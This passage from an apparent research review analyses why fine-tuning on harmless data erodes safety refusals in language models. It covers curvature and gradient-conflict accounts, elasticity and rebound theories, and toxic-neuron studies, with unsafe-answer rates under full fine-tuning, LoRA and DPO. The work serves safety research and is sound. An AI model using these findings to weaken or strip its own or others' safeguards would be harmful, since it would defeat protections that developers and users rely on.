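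Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the curvature. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models either in the usual way or with sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flat regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. After both versions of a 60-million-parameter model learned a coding dataset equally well, the loss on general text had risen by 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.1 in the sharpness-aware one. The sharpness-aware model also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning update.

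Using the method only in a late phase of pretraining reduced forgetting in a one-billion-parameter model by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. It gave no benefit after fine-tuning on a music dataset, and Watts and colleagues don't know why. The loss predicted from the curvature term was usually higher than the actual loss, and the prediction was least accurate for fine-tuning at high learning rates, so the formula is a guide only for small updates. These experiments tested general abilities from pretraining, which may not behave like a narrowly trained refusal.

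Curvature and conflict can both raise the loss on an old task in the same step. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) examined individual updates to Pythia and Qwen models. One Pythia update raised the old loss by 0.100, of which curvature accounted for 0.050. Another raised it by 0.139, of which curvature accounted for 0.041. In a separate experiment, an update raised the old loss even though the first-order term predicted a fall.

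### Where refusals are sensitive

Guo and colleagues looked for this kind of curvature in refusals. They used three versions of each of their two models: the released version, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. Each example paired a harmful request with a refusal written by GPT-4o.

H is too large to compute for models of this size, so they used a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix instead. They took the gradient gᵢ of the log probability of a refusal for each of 100 harmful prompts, then averaged the products gᵢgᵢᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of this average is their measure of sharpness, and its eigenvector is the direction in which refusals are most sensitive. For example, if three prompts give the gradients (1, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 5), the eigenvalues are about 0.33 and 13.7, so a single direction accounts for 98% of their sum.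 As a control, they repeated the measurement on science questions with the correct answers.

| Measurement in Llama | Refusals | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top direction, all layers | 0.491 | 0.271 |
| Share of the top five directions, all layers | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Share of the top direction, second-to-last layer | 0.718 | 0.223 |
| Change in last-layer sharpness after 100 harmless examples | × 11.2 | × 1.2 |

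The first three rows describe the model before the extra safety training, and the shares are of the 64 largest eigenvalues. The last row covers the matrix that holds the value vectors of the feed-forward neurons. In the middle layers, the sharpness for refusals kept falling during the harmless training, so only the end of the network became more sensitive. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that the training disrupts "output routing", their term for the step that turns this recognition into a refusal.

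These figures have other possible explanations. The gradients for refusals might point in similar directions simply because refusals tend to resemble each other, while the answers to science questions differ. Harmless questions that all have the same answer would be a useful control.

The changes in sharpness may also partly result from the model gaining or losing refusals. The extra safety training reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Since the gradient on a token with probability p has size 1 − p, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 for every token of a refusal would alone shrink the squared gradients a hundredfold. When later training makes refusals unlikely again, the gradients grow and the measured sharpness rises. This doesn't explain why only the last layers sharpened, so the location of the change is the more informative part of the result.

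The timing also fits the theory poorly. Just before the harmless training, the safety-trained models were much flatter than the released ones, and a flat region should protect a behaviour from small updates. Yet after that training, the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples had an unsafe-answer rate of 85.7%, compared with 75.4% for the released model. The version with 10,000 examples did better, at 59.6%. For the theory to hold, sensitivity would have to develop during the harmless training, and Guo and colleagues measured it only before and after.

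*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss landscape for harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. This result is compatible with a sharper last layer only if the sharpening is very local.

### Does the refusal fail in the last layer?

Guo and colleagues next examined activations by applying the logit lens at the first position of the answer and comparing the scores of a set of refusal words and a set of compliance words. In the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, refusal words scored higher near the output. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, their scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal signal was therefore still present, but it no longer determined the answer.

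Guo and colleagues tested for a cause by copying the residual stream, one layer at a time, from the model that refused into the one that had stopped refusing. They measured the refusal margin, which is the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliance word. Copying at deeper layers restored more of the margin, and copying after the final layer restored 96.9% of it. Copying in the other direction made the margin negative in the model that had refused. They infer that the computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change.

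The patch doesn't support that inference, because a patch this late also carries the effects of all the earlier layers. It would transfer nearly all of the difference between any two models with similar output matrices. A more informative test would transfer only the final layer's own contribution, or restore that layer's original weights without changing the rest of the network. Until someone runs such a test, the pattern of sharpness is the main evidence for damage in the last layers.

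After the training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the unsafe-answer rate back to zero in both model families, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Starting each answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the rate without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

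Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge behind refusals remains intact. The effect of the phrase supports this only weakly, because even a pretrained Llama-2 without safety training mostly continued refusals that Qi and colleagues had started for it. The 10 examples are stronger evidence, because a model would be unlikely to learn from so few which requests to refuse. But settling the question would require knowing how many examples a model without any safety training needs to reach the same rate, and that comparison is missing.

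### The test of gradient conflict

If conflict caused the collapse, training on harmless examples with little conflict should leave refusals intact. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama with two rankings of Alpaca examples. The first ordered examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful answers, and the second came from Guan and colleagues. The table shows the unsafe-answer rate after training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples and on 100 random ones.

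| Extra safety training | Least similar to harmful answers | Lowest in the ranking from Guan and colleagues | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The lowest-ranked examples usually did less damage than random ones, with one exception in the bottom row. But the rate never fell below 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but isn't needed to cause it.

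That conclusion depends on the low-ranked examples having little conflict, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did. He and colleagues had found that similarity to harmful answers isn't enough to sort examples properly. When they ranked Alpaca examples by that measure alone, the lowest-ranked ones gave an unsafe-answer rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the top-ranked ones. The rate for the lowest-ranked examples fell to 3.8% only when the ranking also included similarity to safe answers. Guo and colleagues used the ranking without safe answers, and their rates of 53% to 55% are close to the 53.1% from the same ranking in the earlier study, although the models and test requests differed.

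The other ranking is also a poor test of conflict, because it depends on the size of an example's own gradient, and a small gradient can still point directly against refusals. The experiment shows that harmless data don't have to be specially selected to break refusals, but gradient conflict could still be the cause. Repeating the experiment with the ranking that includes safe answers would be a fairer test.

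### The training method matters

Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, which makes low-rank updates, and ASAM, an adaptive version of sharpness-aware minimisation. Both methods should protect a sensitive link. The table gives unsafe-answer rates after training on Alpaca.

| Model and extra safety training | Full, 100 examples | ASAM, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
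| Llama, none | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 examples | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

LoRA prevented most of the early collapse. The released Llama model even became slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning, when its rate was 6.2%. The protection weakened with 5,000 examples, which Guo and colleagues attribute to drift that accumulates over many updates. ASAM helped Qwen considerably but Llama much less. If sharpness were the main cause, ASAM, which directly reduces it, should arguably have done better than LoRA. However, the runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the table doesn't show how much of each result is due to the method rather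 than its settings.

Full fine-tuning also did broad damage to Llama. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score after 100 examples was still 68.2%. The collapse in Llama came from a training run harsh enough to harm abilities unrelated to safety. A damaged model's answers are also harder for a safety judge to classify.

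Qwen is better evidence that the link is specifically fragile, because its unsafe-answer rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. The result also isn't limited to supervised safety training. In a Llama model that had learned to refuse through DPO, the unsafe-answer rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and to 67.9% after 5,000.

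A gentler training run may avoid much of the damage. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poorly chosen settings often cause the loss of safety, and they reduced an unsafe-answer rate of 16% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully. This fits the curvature formula, in which damage grows with the square of the distance moved. But *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model with weak initial safety lost a substantial part of it even at a conservative learning rate.

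### Curvature that steers the updates

A sensitive link explains why moving the weights in certain directions is harmful, but not why harmless training would move them that way. If refusals depend on d directions in a space of n weights, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length in those directions. For a model with billions of weights and a few sensitive directions, that share is close to zero. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training towards the sensitive directions.

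Their theory assumes three conditions, which they call the alignment instability condition. The behaviour must depend strongly on a few directions, the new task's gradient must at first be almost perpendicular to them, and that gradient must turn towards them as training proceeds, which is called curvature coupling.

In the two-weight example, the behaviour's loss is again 10b², and both weights start at zero. The new task's loss is −a − ab. Its slope with respect to b is −a, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only a. As a grows, the slope gets steeper and b starts to change too. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so the behaviour's loss is about 10(t²/2)² = 2.5t⁴. Doubling this short training time therefore makes the damage about 16 times as large.

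Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Early in training, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², and the damage is proportional to the square of the movement, so the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. This could make a smooth process look like a sudden failure. Keeping the first updates perpendicular to the sensitive directions also wouldn't be enough to prevent the damage, because later updates turn towards those directions.

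The proof assumes the three conditions, but the experiments tested them only in part. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix for safe answers, but they could not measure curvature coupling because it requires too much computation. Their claim that the damage is inevitable therefore depends on a condition that nobody has checked in these models.

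They instead calculated an overlap score, δᵀFδ, from a compressed version of each fine-tuned model's total weight change δ. After full fine-tuning on seven datasets, the score mostly separated the datasets that caused a lot of damage from those that caused little, except for one selected set of Alpaca examples. This supports the idea that damage depends on movement in sensitive directions. But a high score could result from either curvature or ordinary gradient conflict moving the weights in those directions. The score also requires the final weight change, so it can't predict damage before fine-tuning.

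With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track the damage. LoRA also protected the models unevenly. Springer and colleagues rated answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. After training on 100 school mathematics problems, it scored 1.10 with LoRA and 1.38 with full fine-tuning. The same problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63 with LoRA and to 3.42 with full fine-tuning. After training on a dataset of risky financial advice, the Llama model was more harmful with LoRA (4.71) than with full fine-tuning (3.82).

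If curvature steers the weights, as the theory holds, they should move towards danger slowly at first and then faster. The drift that Wang and colleagues observed in Qwen3-8B was fast at first and then slowed, which looks more like the effect of a gradient that pointed that way from the start. The comparison is imperfect, because their danger directions came from training on harmful answers and may differ from the directions in which refusals are most sensitive.

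### Measuring both terms at every step

The most direct test measures the gradient and curvature terms separately while a behaviour disappears. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* does this for Pythia-70M. The study fine-tuned the model on mixes of narrow and pretraining data, varying the share of narrow data. It then continued training on pretraining data alone and split each step's change in the fine-tuning loss into these two terms.

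The curvature term became more important as the share of narrow data rose. This could partly be because the model fit the narrow data more closely, which would shrink the gradient and make the curvature term relatively larger. But the curvature along the direction of the later updates also rose steadily with that share, which a smaller gradient wouldn't explain. Later training could therefore remove the fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients of the old and new data did not conflict.

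This measurement is better evidence for the curvature mechanism than the final-layer patch or the overlap score, because it tracks the loss through the steps that erase the behaviour. Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the behaviour more durable, and the measurement suggests that this is because later updates then meet less curvature. However, the model is about a hundredth the size of those Guo and colleagues studied, and the later training used pretraining text instead of harmless instructions. Nobody has yet made the same measurement for refusals in a chat model.

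## Later training as a return to earlier outputs

Several studies report that once refusals break, the model's answers move back towards those it gave before fine-tuning. A sensitive link near the output would explain why refusals break easily, but not this return, because damage alone could leave a model that answers in fragments or in some entirely new way. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the tendency to return elasticity and attribute it to the difference in size between the two training sets, arguing that a model trained on a huge dataset and then a tiny one loses its fit to the tiny one first.

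### The compression argument

The argument starts from a link between prediction and compression. A program can compress text with a language model by using −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The training loss is proportional to the total number of bits, so a model with a lower loss on a dataset also compresses it better. Ji and colleagues therefore treat training on several datasets as compressing them together, and calculate how well the shared code fits each one.

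The calculation needs strong simplifications. It assumes that every token is 0 or 1, so the possible answers form a tree, and that a model of limited size learns the tree's probabilities only down to a certain depth. The model's probabilities are taken to be an average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by dataset size. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities at the ends of the branches follow a Pareto distribution (many small values and a few very large ones) with the same parameters for every dataset.

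Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, D₂ a small one, such as the fine-tuning examples, and D₃ a still smaller addition. According to the theorem, as D₃ grows, the compression of D₂ changes faster than that of D₁ by a factor proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|, the ratio of their sizes. Ji and colleagues compare D₁ and D₂ to two springs joined end to end, with each dataset's size corresponding to a spring's stiffness. The same force stretches the less stiff spring further.

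A simpler calculation shows how such a ratio can arise. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the average loss on D₁ and D₂. A model that minimises the total loss on both datasets satisfies |D₁|g₁ + |D₂|g₂ = 0. A small weight change δ changes the two average losses by g₁ · δ and g₂ · δ, so the average loss on D₂ changes |D₁|/|D₂| times as much as the average loss on D₁, in the opposite direction.

Suppose the pretraining data contain 10,000 answers to some kind of request, 80% of them compliant, and fine-tuning adds 100 answers, 80% of them refusals. A model that fits the combined data complies 79.41% of the time. Ten more compliant answers raise this to 79.43%, which increases the average loss on the fine-tuning answers by about 0.00074 and reduces the loss on the pretraining answers by about a hundredth as much. Ten more refusals would instead have improved the fit to the fine-tuning answers,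 so the direction of the change depends on the new data, while the sizes of the datasets determine how much each fit changes.

The theorem is therefore a weak basis for predicting a return. Under the theorem, both fits also change in the same direction, and the paper defines its compression measure in a way that contradicts its statement about which direction is better. Only the result about the relative size of the changes is safe to use.

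The theorem also describes training on a mixture, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining. In the example, a model trained on everything at once would refuse about 21% of the time, barely more than the 20% in the pretraining answers. Fine-tuning after pretraining can push refusals close to 100%. The model is then near a minimum of the loss on the fine-tuning data, not of the combined loss, so the balance between g₁ and g₂ no longer holds. Applying the theorem to a fine-tuned model therefore requires assuming that later training moves the weights back towards the best fit to the mixture, even though the pretraining data are no longer part of the training.

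### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues describe elasticity as a combination of resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original outputs, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's quick return to those outputs.

To test resistance, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama-3 8B on three datasets, saving each model at three points. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier outputs in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 when the last version was trained on the first version's outputs, and 0.235 in the opposite direction. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

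The results are impressively consistent, but the two directions used different target texts, and a loss can be lower because the text is easier for any model to predict. The comparisons also tested only a return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model itself.

Ji and colleagues tested rebound on two tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and answering requests safely. They trained Llama-2 7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on a larger number of good examples started with better scores but lost them faster, and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline then levelled off. They interpret the steep decline as rebound and the levelling off as resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained outputs.

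The most informative part of the result is that the better-trained models' scores fell below the others'. A score that starts higher has further to fall, and any score flattens near its minimum, but neither fact explains why the scores crossed. However, the later data were the opposite of the earlier data, so a model that learns to write negative reviews may simply be imitating its new examples. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. The effect therefore does not depend on which kind of review comes first, but the second dataset still opposed the first.

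The effect grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the trained behaviour faster at first and then more slowly. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed the effect on film reviews, one of the few results in this literature from a larger model. The effect on film reviews persisted when DPO replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second stage.

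Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining by using versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Versions with more pretraining lost the fine-tuned behaviour faster at first, and versions saved between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens showed the same trend. The compression argument predicts this, since more pretraining data means a larger |D₁|. A competing explanation is that larger and better-trained models tend to learn any new data faster, including the bad examples. Training each model on the bad examples without first training it on the good ones would show how much of the difference comes from faster learning. Ji and colleagues leave open how strongly elasticity depends on model size, and say that the Pareto assumption needs empirical study.

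### Where harmless training leads

Harmless later data provide a better test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen either at random or by gradient size. They used KL divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned models' outputs were from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model.

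| Model | Dolly examples | Unsafe-answer rate | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

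Before this training, 2.1% of Qwen's answers and 3.2% of Llama's were unsafe. In both models, the examples that did more damage also left the outputs closer to those of the pretrained model. Llama's outputs were still much closer to the chat model's, so any return was partial. The size of the movement is also unclear, because the comparison doesn't include the distance between the original pretrained and chat models.

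Answer length may be another reason for the pattern. The examples with large gradients mostly called for short answers, such as a label or a single fact, whereas chat models tend to write at length. A model that learns to answer briefly loses a habit it gained in chat training. This could bring it closer to the pretrained model even if later training has no general tendency to do so.

Bach and colleagues looked for a pull in the weights of chat models back towards their pretrained values. They compared the gradients with the direction from the chat model's weights to the pretrained ones. In each part of the network, they used only the 1,000 weights that chat training had changed most. In some final-layer weights, examples with large gradients matched this direction slightly better than examples with medium ones, with cosine similarities of 0.119 against 0.104 in Qwen and 0.104 against 0.102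 in Llama. The middle layers showed no difference. They call this evidence preliminary.

If models return to what they learned in pretraining, models with different pretraining should return to different behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) makes this testable with four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI systems. Each model chose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. The ordinary pretrained model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the data, reduced this to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

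All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included good examples. Pretraining therefore had a lasting influence, which fits the elasticity view. But the model whose pretraining data included bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, which that view does not predict.

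Tice and colleagues also report that the influence of pretraining persists through benign tampering with the models' capabilities. This does not establish that later training returns a model to earlier outputs, because fine-tuning had removed little behaviour for it to bring back. The safety examples used in fine-tuning concerned misuse, not the kinds of scenario in the test, and lowered the ordinary model's rate of the behaviour only modestly.

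### A driving force and a rebound force

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) calculate how a single training step changes a model's behaviour. They define an alignment score S as the probability, averaged over prompts, that an answer sampled from the model belongs to a chosen set of "aligned" answers. The set can contain safe answers, positive film reviews or any other kind of answer that a judge can recognise.

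The derivation is easiest to follow when each answer is a single token. The model converts its token scores into probabilities π. If the new data contain the tokens with frequencies p, a training step with learning rate η changes the scores by ηK(p − π). Here K is the kernel, a matrix that describes how much a weight update that raises one token's score also raises another's. To first order, the alignment score then changes by

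ΔS = η π⁺π⁻ (π̃⁺ − π̃⁻) · K(p − π).

In this formula, π⁺ is the model's current probability of giving an aligned answer, and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺ is the probability of a non-aligned one. The vector π̃⁺ holds the probability of each token given that the answer is aligned, and π̃⁻ does the same for non-aligned answers. Each vector sums to 1.

Huang and colleagues split the result into two parts. The part that contains p is the driving force, which comes from the new data. The part that contains −π is the rebound force, which comes from the model's own distribution. The simplest kernel is the identity matrix, for which an update to one token's score affects no other token. The two forces are then

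rebound = −π⁺Σ(π̃⁺)² + π⁻Σ(π̃⁻)²,

driving = Σ(π̃⁺ − π̃⁻)p,

where each sum runs over all tokens. A sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. It equals 1 if a single token has all the probability, and 1/n if n tokens share it equally.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, so π⁺ = 0.9, and its non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten first tokens. If all aligned answers start with the same token, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten first tokens, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The rebound force is about 11 times as strong for the narrow behaviour, where all aligned answers start with the same token.

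But the rebound force never acts alone, because every training step also applies a driving force from its data. The table adds this force for three kinds of later data.

| Later data | Aligned answers on one token | Aligned answers spread over ten |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | −0.89 + 0.89 = 0 | −0.08 + 0.08 = 0 |
| Non-aligned answers, spread evenly | −0.89 − 0.10 = −0.99 | −0.08 − 0.10 = −0.18 |
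| The same aligned answers as before | −0.89 + 1.00 = 0.11 | −0.08 + 0.10 = 0.02 |

When the data match what the model already produces, the forces cancel and nothing changes. In this simple form, narrowness makes a behaviour change 5.5 times as fast in either direction. The behaviour disappears faster when the data oppose it and, as the last row shows, strengthens faster when the data support it.

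The formula has the same structure for longer answers, but it adds the contributions of every token position. The kernel also links different prompts, so training on one prompt can change the answer to another.

### Tests on three models

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They used the pretrained versions to avoid interference from earlier safety training, and first fine-tuned them on Alpaca so the models could follow instructions. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because even its pretrained release had some safety training.

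In the main safety experiment, models were trained first on safe answers to harmful requests and then on unsafe ones. The share of safe answers quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. The same happened with film reviews, in both directions. Bad behaviour can be reversed quickly too. Models trained on harmful advice gave far fewer misaligned answers after only a few steps of training on good advice.

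These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the rebound force. The second dataset opposed the first, so the driving force pushed in the same direction. To test the role of narrowness, Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests, from least to most diverse:

- one fixed refusal sentence for every request
- a random choice from ten refusal sentences
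- safe answers written by Qwen3-8B
- those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical.

Models trained on more diverse safety data had higher safety scores after the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on narrower safety data lost safety faster, even when they started from equal scores. This happened whether the later training used unsafe answers or Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues reason that unrelated data produce only a small driving force, so the safety loss under Alpaca mainly reflects the rebound force.

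This reasoning has two problems. The formula multiplies all of p − π by the kernel, so if Alpaca prompts have little connection with harmful requests, the rebound force shrinks along with the driving force. The models had also trained on Alpaca just before their safety training, so the second stage returned them to familiar data and may have corrected a side effect of the safety training. A model that has seen only one refusal sentence could start to refuse harmless requests too, and training on Alpaca would undo this. The experiment would be more convincing if it used a dataset the models had never seen and measured how often they refused harmless requests.

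The four datasets also differ in ways other than diversity. Full answers from another model are probably longer and explain more than a stock refusal, and Huang and colleagues ranked the sets by how they had made them, without measuring their diversity. The lower first-stage scores are also hard to explain with the simple formula, in which narrow data strengthen a behaviour faster. The effect of narrow data on later loss is still a useful finding, since it appeared in two models, with three random seeds, and under two kinds of later training. Higher curvature after narrow training could also explain the effect.

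#### Faster relearning

The theory also predicts that some effect of a behaviour remains after it is reversed. Later training can bring π⁺ back to its old value without restoring π̃⁺, the distribution within the aligned answers. If the model still assigns higher probability to the particular safe answers it once learned, the driving force will be stronger when it is trained on them again. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming.

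One test added a third training stage that repeated the data from the first. To make the comparison fair, this stage started from versions of the models whose scores had returned to within half a percentage point of their level before the first stage for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour in the third. This held for safe answers, misaligned answers, and both positive and negative film reviews.

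At the start of the third stage, Gemma-2-2B also gave the original training answers a higher probability than it had before any of this training. In one run with safe answers, the average log probability per token was −1.376 before the first stage. After the first stage and the reversal, it was −1.152 when the first stage lasted 128 steps and −1.041 when it lasted 1,024. The misalignment results were noisier and did not always rise with the length of the first stage.

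So the model's distribution remained changed even though the behaviour had returned to its starting level. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain this remaining difference, because its size depends on how long the first stage lasted. Some of it may simply be due to the reversal stage using the same kind of text, such as more film reviews, which could make the original examples more probable even with the opposite sentiment. If a longer first stage also took longer to reverse, the models would have seen more of this text. Training a model only on the reversal data, for the same number of steps, would show how much this matters.

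#### Limits of the theory

Huang and colleagues restrict their account to supervised fine-tuning on limited data with a relatively stable kernel, and say its validity at industrial scale is unclear. They derived some intermediate results without assuming supervised fine-tuning, but have not extended the two-force split to DPO or reinforcement learning. The formula also holds only for small steps, and they used very low learning rates, between 0.0000002 and 0.000001.

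The assumption about the kernel has some independent support. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the initial kernel. Nobody can compute the forces for models this large, so Huang and colleagues inferred them from behaviour. They describe their experiments as showing consistency with the theory, not as measuring the forces.

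### Does "return" name a cause?

Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a simple operation with a much smaller dataset can bring it close to its state before fine-tuning. Under that definition, saying that a model reverted because it is elastic only restates the observation. The compression theorem was meant to explain why models revert, but it covers models trained on all the data at once. Without that explanation, elasticity is a summary of several regularities, the most specific being the dependence on pretraining.

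The rebound force is closer to a mechanism, because it follows from the training rule and predicts effects of narrowness and repetition. But it does not pull the model towards its earlier outputs, because its formula contains only the model's current probabilities and the kernel, with no term for the pretrained distribution. With the identity kernel, the force lowers each token's score in proportion to its probability, which pushes the model towards giving all tokens equal probability. In the example with one aligned token and ten non-aligned ones, the force vanishes when the model gives aligned answers 1/11 of the time (about 9%), whether the pretrained model had given them 1% or 50% of the time.

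With a realistic kernel, the balance point would be elsewhere, and pretraining could influence it through the weights. A model might also return to its earlier outputs without a separate elastic force. The new data might resemble the pretraining data, in which case the driving force causes the return. Or fine-tuning might have left the old abilities in place and later training weakened whatever suppressed them, which is the kind of small, reversible change that the studies of wrappers and offsets describe.

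The accounts make different predictions for two models that were pretrained differently but give the same answers after fine-tuning. If there is a pull towards pretraining, training both models on the same unrelated data should move each towards its own earlier outputs. If only the rebound force acts, both should change in the same way, provided that their kernels are similar. Tice and colleagues trained models with suitably different pretraining, but those models can't be used for this test because they still behaved differently after identical fine-tuning.

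## Is the change in a few neurons or spread across the network?

If a fine-tuned behaviour depended on a few neurons, a developer could probably protect it by freezing their weights during later training. If fine-tuning had instead changed many thousands of neurons slightly, freezing a few would achieve little, and freezing all of them would stop the model from learning anything new. The toy counting models fit the first description, since deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back. Lee and colleagues describe preference training as a mix of the two, in which DPO makes small changes to many weights, and these changes work by making a small set of toxic neurons less active.

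### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues tested the second part of that account in four models. They trained each one with DPO to be less toxic, then chose the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe's direction. They set those neurons' activations in each original model to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works by making toxic neurons less active, this patch should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

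| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.488 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.191 | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.455 | 0.488 | 0.482 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 16.5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

In GPT-2, DPO lowered the score by 0.545 − 0.210 = 0.335, and the patch lowered it by 0.545 − 0.465 = 0.080. The patch therefore reproduced 0.080 / 0.335, or 23.9%, of DPO's effect. (The paper also gives a second score for Mistral after DPO, 0.221, which would raise Mistral's share to 18.2%.)

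The comparison between models is slightly uneven, because 256 neurons are 0.26% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 medium but only 0.06% of those in Llama. This can't fully explain Llama's low share, since Mistral has as many neurons and a share five times as large. In all four models, most of DPO's effect must come from outside these 256 neurons.

### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron adds to the residual stream along the toxicity direction. For a neuron with activation m and value vector v, this contribution is m(v · w), where w is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. DPO can lower the contribution in four ways, depending on the signs of v · w and m. The activations and contributions in the table below are invented to show the arithmetic, but the last two columns give each group's measured share of the neurons whose contribution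 fell.

| v · w | Activation | Contribution | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (toxic) | 0.50 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.80 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| 2 (toxic) | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.20 → −0.24 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| −2 (anti-toxic) | 0.50 → 0.60 | −1.00 → −1.20 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| −2 (anti-toxic) | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues considered only the kind of neuron in the first row. The groups are very uneven in GPT-2 because about 87% of its neurons have slightly negative average activations, compared with about half in the other three models.

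Only 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO. The others contributed more, so the fall in toxicity is the net effect of two large opposing changes that mostly cancel.

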